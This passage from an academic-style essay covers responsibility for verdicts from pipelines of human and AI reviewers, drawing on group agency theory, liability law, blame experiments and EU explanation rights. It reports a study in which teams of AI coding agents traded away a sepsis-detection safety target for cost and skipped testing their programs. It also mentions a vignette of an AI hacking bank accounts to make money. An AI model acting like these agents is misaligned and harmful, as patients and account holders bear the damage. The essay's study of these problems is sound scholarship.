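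A defender of the guarantee test can reply that it was never meant to be sufficient for blame. The survey *Responsibility Gaps* lists causal control, relevant knowledge and the opportunity to act otherwise among the usual conditions. The test covers only the last, in a demanding form. The survey also separates accountability, which makes someone a proper target of blame, from answerability, which means owing others an explanation. An approver who could have refused a change may owe the company an explanation even if her decision was reasonable and she deserves no blame.

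The test is therefore more useful for designing a pipeline than for judging people afterwards. It can show a company, before anything goes wrong, that nobody will be able to correct a wrongful refusal. To find out who was careless, the company has to look at what each participant knew and did.

### Naming a safety lead

Someone who can prevent a harm may still leave the task to others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* with AI agents that built software. They compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

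One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching enough of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents couldn't meet both goals and had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit.

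Teams chose savings more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

In the other software task, agents built a program to recommend news articles. It had to attract many views while keeping misinformation out of its top 50. The table shows how much each arrangement improved safety over the ordinary team, across all five models. Safety is the share of sepsis cases caught in one task and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation in the other.

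| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 (could be chance) | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (could be chance) |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file. The safety document set out the safety requirements, and the manager shared it with all the coders. Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents review each other's work, in some versions with instructions to look for safety problems, but this didn't reliably help in either task.

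In the sepsis task, the gap also didn't close when every coder was told that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem they saw. All the coders could already edit files in the shared workspace, so naming one of them as lead gave that coder few new powers. Naming a lead seems to have helped mainly by settling whose job it was.

Another model read the transcripts to see what the agents had done. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to run the finished sepsis program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it when they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams, and for 76% of the improvement from a safety lead. They accounted for only 6% of the improvement from the document, which probably worked by making the coders more cautious. The researchers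 assigned the arrangements at random but not the behaviours, so these percentages don't prove that the behaviours caused the differences.

The news task gives weaker support to the same explanation. The three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the difference between single agents and teams in that task, which could be chance, and a safety lead alone made almost no difference. The safest choice for a company would be to both appoint a lead and write the document, although doing both closed only about two thirds of the gap in the news task.

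Srinivasan and colleagues distinguish their "diffusion of responsibility" from Naumov and Tao's. They use the term for agents who would prevent a harm when working alone but fail to do so in a team, while Naumov and Tao use it for an outcome that several participants could each have prevented. A pipeline can have either problem without the other. For example, an approver with full power over every case removes Naumov and Tao's kind of diffusion, but she may still assume that the reviewers have checked the input field.

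## Holding the group, its members or its operator to account

The definitions in the last section apply to individual participants. Under several of them, no participant is responsible in the case with three objections, where the pipeline deployed a change that every reviewer would have blocked. But the company that runs the pipeline could also answer for the result. It might deserve blame as an agent in its own right, or it might simply have to pay for the damage because it chose to operate the pipeline.

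### Reasons that belong to the group

Suppose the company counts only verdicts and refuses the change in the first table. When a customer asks why, the company reports its reviewers' majority view on each point. It says that the change is correct, secure and in scope, and that the company deploys every change that meets those conditions. Together, these statements are a reason to deploy the change.

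Pettit argues that a group with lasting purposes can't tolerate contradictions like this, because nobody could rely on what it says. It has to reason from the premises it has accepted, even when they lead to a verdict its members reject. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, he presents this as a choice between enforcing "the discipline of reason" on each member, as the conclusion-based rule does, and enforcing it on the group, as the premise-based rule does.

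The company could also become consistent by keeping the refusal and recording the change as insecure. But it would then be choosing the reason to fit the verdict, and a customer who proved that the change was secure would not have rebutted the real grounds for the refusal. This is the best argument for letting the premises decide.

The objection is that no reviewer believes all of the resulting reasons. After deploying the change that drew three objections, the company can say that the change was correct, secure and in scope. An outsider can test each reason by asking B and H about correctness, A and H about security, and A and B about scope. But the company can't honestly claim that these reasons persuaded anyone to deploy.

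In *Collectivizing Public Reason*, Moen considers several ways for a group to give reasons when its members' combined judgments are inconsistent. Moen defends deliberation, arguing that it encourages members to share information and leads to the outcomes they find most acceptable. This would answer the objection if each reviewer ended up holding the whole set of reasons. But in the experiments on model panels, reviewers often reached agreement by deferring to the majority.

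### Excuses the company lacks

Giving reasons also matters to whether a group can deserve blame. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues that corporations are fit to bear responsibility because they are "conversable" agents, meaning that others can challenge their actions with reasons and get reasons in return.

In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) uses Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company had very poor safety standards, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. The law didn't treat the company as a responsible agent either, so the disaster was in effect handled as bad luck.

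A group can be blameless even when none of its members is to blame. List imagines a freak stampede in a town centre, in which people get hurt although the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly. The crowd is too disorganised to bear responsibility. List says a group can bear responsibility only if it can make moral judgments about its choices and act on them, has access to the information it needs, and controls what it does.

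A software company can meet these conditions, but the pipeline alone probably can't. A script that deploys changes when each of three vote counts reaches two can't judge whether it ought to deploy them, though it may still be an agent under List's definition, which is broad enough to include a thermostat.

Pettit (2007), in *Responsibility Incorporated*, adds that members may have excuses the group lacks. A, B and H each have the excuse that they found a fault and thought the company should refuse the change. The company had all their answers in its log and could have noticed that none of the three supported deployment.

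Blaming the company doesn't excuse everyone inside it. List thinks individuals can share responsibility if they knowingly and willingly carry out the group's actions, authorise them or design the organisation. In the software company, they could be the approver who signed, the manager who let the pipeline go live, and the engineer who chose the rule.

List also mentions a broader causal test, under which people contribute to an outcome if their action is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for it. In the case with three objections, all three reviewers meet this test because the change needed all six of their yes votes on the premises. They also meet it if they all carelessly accept everything, since any two yes votes are enough for a premise and each reviewer's vote belongs to such a pair. The test therefore counts the careless reviewers as contributors, which the pivotal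 test did not. But it also counts B, who warned about the input field and merely accepted the other two premises. List presents the test as a minimal condition for having contributed, so it doesn't settle whether B deserves blame.

### From corporations to AI systems

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List extends this argument to machines. Corporations and autonomous AI systems are both goal-directed agents distinct from any individual human. List suggests that a group agent is a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. When either causes harm, the people involved may have acted carefully and bear less responsibility than the harm seems to call for.

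List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility for what it does, or its legal representatives are. This may require assets or insurance to cover fines and compensation. If a morally responsible system isn't realistic, List suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if they did nothing wrong.

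*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, disputes both parts of the proposal. Requiring moral agency could keep a medical system off the market even if it diagnosed patients better than doctors do and regulators could withdraw it when problems appeared. Strict liability would place the full cost on someone who List assumes isn't fully responsible. People who run a corporation have agreed to answer for it, but nobody has an equivalent role for an AI tool that keeps changing after it is sold. Its programmers may have lost contact with it, and the hospital that bought it may not notice every change. The reply suggests no-fault insurance, which would compensate patients without making any one party liable.

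The objection that it is unfair to make a blameless party pay is strongest when the harm comes from a model's unpredictable behaviour, and much weaker when the combining rule caused it. A company may be unable to foresee that B will misread a particular file. But it can work out before the first vote that three reviewers deciding three premises by simple majority may approve something they all reject, and it can prevent this by changing the threshold or adding a check.

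### Mixed groups and many hands

A company that replaces most of its staff with AI agents might become harder to blame. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox starts from the idea that only agents with some grasp of moral matters can be culpable. A dog that dirties a carpet has no such grasp, and many philosophers think current AI systems don't either. A group can grasp moral matters through its human members, even if its other members are AI systems. But Storrs-Fox argues that a mixed group is culpable for an action only if it could apply that grasp to it, which requires people to play an appropriate part in bringing the action about.

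We also can't always blame the human members as a separate group. Storrs-Fox compares them to a company's left-handed employees, who have no goals or actions of their own as a group. If AI agents took over all the right-handed employees' jobs, the left-handed employees still wouldn't be an agent as a group.

Storrs-Fox's essay leaves open which human roles are enough to make a company culpable. In the case with three objections, H's yes votes on correctness and security helped the change pass, but H wanted to block it, and H's view of the whole change had no effect. It would be odd if H's role made the company culpable. An approver who saw the three refusals and could act on them is a better candidate. So is the engineer who chose the rule, although that engineer made a moral judgment about a policy, not about this deployment.

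If Storrs-Fox is right, removing people from a pipeline could also remove the company's culpability. Storrs-Fox concludes that regulators and corporate leaders should make sure people have suitable places in mixed groups.

Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, doubts that AI creates a new kind of responsibility gap. We can either accept that a collective is responsible or look for responsible individuals, which raises the old "problem of many hands", where many people each contribute a little to a harm.

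The pipeline supports much of this claim, because the votes of A, B and H would produce the same unendorsed verdict if all three were human. But replacing two people with models changes how much blame the panel's members can bear. Three careless engineers could share responsibility for a bad deployment. If A and B can't bear any, H is the only member who can, and H's share doesn't obviously grow to cover theirs.

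### Making the operator pay

Holding the operator liable avoids most of these questions. If attackers stole a customer's data, the customer would not have to prove which vote caused the deployment or that a company can have a moral grasp of anything. The company chose the reviewers, the premises and the thresholds, and it benefits from faster reviews. It can also buy insurance, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to look for unendorsed verdicts before they do harm. A no-fault fund would also compensate the customer, but it would do less to make the company fix its rule unless the company's contributions rose with its risks.

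List records a referee's suggestion that those who deploy an AI system could be vicariously liable for it, much as employers are liable for what employees do at work. Vicarious liability might require the system to have acted unreasonably by an objective standard. In the case with three objections, every reviewer may have acted reasonably, and the only fault may be in how the script combined their answers. A claim based on one reviewer's conduct could then fail, unless the court treated the whole pipeline as the agent. Strict liability avoids this problem because it doesn't require fault.

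Liability can also distort decisions. A customer can sue over a harmful deployment, but few people are likely to sue because a useful change arrived a month late. A company that pays only for wrongful approvals has a reason to refuse too much. A person who lost a loan or a job can also be compensated without learning why it happened.

### Whom people blame

Jurors, managers and colleagues will assign blame whatever philosophers conclude, and recent experiments give some idea of how. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 people. Participants read about a two-member team that had mishandled bank loans, for example by discriminating against applicants, and weren't told which member had caused the error. They divided responsibility between a human employee and a partner. In some versions,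 the participant was the employee.

The employee received roughly 7 to 14 more points out of 100 when the partner was an AI system than when it was another person. In the first study, people gave themselves 48 points with an AI partner and 41 with a human one. Participants saw the AI as less free to make its own choices, and this perception statistically accounted for a little under half of the difference in the second study. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies.

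Giving the AI a larger role seems to have the opposite effect. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) showed each of 300 adults one of three versions of a flawed legal recommendation.

| What the AI did | Human reviewer's responsibility (1–7) | AI's responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
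| Made a recommendation that the reviewer could revise | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, leaving mainly procedural checks | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The versions changed the AI's abilities and the reviewer's authority together, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The results are compatible with those of Nyilasy and colleagues. H might get more blame than a member of an all-human panel, but less as the models take over more of the work.

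Dividing an AI system into parts may also reduce how much blame people receive. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) described a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. One group gave the user an average of 49.7 points of blame out of 100 when the AI was a single system. Another group gave the user an average of 28.2 when a language model planned the hack and a separate component carried it out, although the user had done the same thing. The division made little difference when the user had ordered the hacking. A pipeline with many components might therefore make its human participants look less blameworthy than a simpler system would.

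Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found in three studies with 628 people that blame depended on who had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, people who blamed one more blamed the other less. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments in which 780 people judged a hospital case where an AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority and the patient died. But here, poor design of the system and its oversight shifted blame towards the IT staff and the board without reducing the nurse's share. Participants also judged the nurse much the same whether the nurse had to authorise every decision or only had the power to intervene. An approver may therefore get little protection from a change in title, or from proof that the company chose a bad rule.

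### The cost of overruling a warning

Experiments with mock jurors are closer to the approver's position. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists accused of missing an abnormality, in one case a brain bleed.

| What jurors learned about the AI | Share siding against the radiologist |
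|---|---|
| Nothing, because the case involved no AI | 56% |
| It also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| It also missed the bleeding, and its all-clear results are sometimes wrong (with the rate) | about 33% |
| It found the bleeding | nearly 75% |

An approver who sees three refusals and deploys anyway is like the radiologist who overruled a correct warning, while one who sees only "all three checks passed" is like the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleeding. If juries treat approvers the way they treat these radiologists, approvers and their employers will have a reason to prefer the less informative screen.

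Better procedure can reduce this penalty. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment with 282 people. Nearly 75% of mock jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. This is another reason to have approvers record their own view before they see the panel's answers.

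Agreeing with an AI can also protect a doctor, at least when the AI recommends standard care. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) analysed judgments from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, collected in 2023 and 2024. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, the US group gave 5.45 to a doctor who accepted the AI's recommendation of standard care and 4.74 to one who rejected it. Both German groups also rated accepting it as more reasonable. When the AI recommended unusual care, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally.

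All these experiments used imagined cases, and none described a verdict that every reviewer had rejected. Jurors might react much more strongly to such a verdict than to an ordinary disagreement with an AI.

### Decisions split between organisations

A pipeline can also harm the person it judges. Suppose a benefits office stops a claimant's payments if she earned more than a set limit, failed to report the income, and had received notice that she must report it. Two models and a caseworker review her case, and each rejects a different finding. Every finding passes 2–1, so the script stops her payments, although all three reviewers would have continued them.

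In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision is allowed on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

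Organisations that share a decision could each claim that another made it. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA outlined how it calculated scores but kept the weights secret and said that its customers made the decisions.

The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, there could be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, since the lender usually can't explain how the agency reached the score. By the same reasoning, a supplier whose model produces a decisive score for the benefits office may be unable to avoid these duties by leaving the last step to the office.

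In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from the customer's data. A complex formula isn't enough, but it may help to show how different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

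Neither case involved a panel of people and models. The benefits office could argue that because a caseworker voted, its decision wasn't solely automated. That argument looks weak if the two models can outvote the caseworker on every finding, but the judgments don't settle whether it would fail.

Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this difficulty. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including some used for public benefits, even if a human takes part in the decision. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it.

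None of these rules expressly entitles the claimant to see each reviewer's votes. The office could tell her that she had earned too much, failed to report it and received the notice. That would sound like a complete explanation, and she would have no way of knowing that no reviewer believed all three statements. But if the office must explain the procedure it actually used, there is a strong case that it should say it took a separate vote on each finding and never counted the reviewers' overall verdicts.

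### A record that supports a challenge

List cites Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", which would record an AI system's sensor readings and internal state so investigators could reconstruct an accident. A pipeline can keep a much simpler record of how it reached its verdict.

| What the office records | What the claimant could show |
|---|---|
| Each reviewer's answer and reasons on every premise | No reviewer accepted all the findings, or one finding rests on a factual mistake |
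| Each reviewer's verdict, asked for separately | Nobody supported the decision, or a reviewer contradicted themselves |
| The combining rule, with its thresholds, order and tie-breaks | A different rule would have reversed the decision |
| The files each reviewer saw, and the model versions and prompts | A reviewer lacked an important document |
| First answers, later changes and the reasons for them | A reviewer dropped an objection without new evidence |
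| What the approver saw and did | The approver could not have known about the refusals |

The office must keep each reviewer's answers together, because no one can tell from separate 2–1 totals whether any reviewer wanted to stop the recipient's payments. It can link the answers with labels such as A, B and H, so it doesn't need to publish the caseworker's name.

With this record, the claimant could point out that every reviewer would have continued her payments. She could also use each reviewer's reasons to decide what evidence to send. If the caseworker doubted that the office ever posted the notice, the claimant could ask for proof of posting. A rerun of the script would show that one more no vote on any finding would have kept her payments going.

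This would be a good reason for someone new to examine the case, but it wouldn't prove that the payments should continue, because the majority may have been right about all three findings. The office should therefore check the disputed facts before it restores the payments or confirms its decision, and it could keep paying her in the meantime.

The same record could help a claimant sue the office, so the office may prefer not to keep it. A legal duty to record reviewers' answers as they give them would remove that choice and make it harder to invent a justification later. If each reviewer examined only one finding, the office should leave the column for overall verdicts blank, because nobody judged the whole case.
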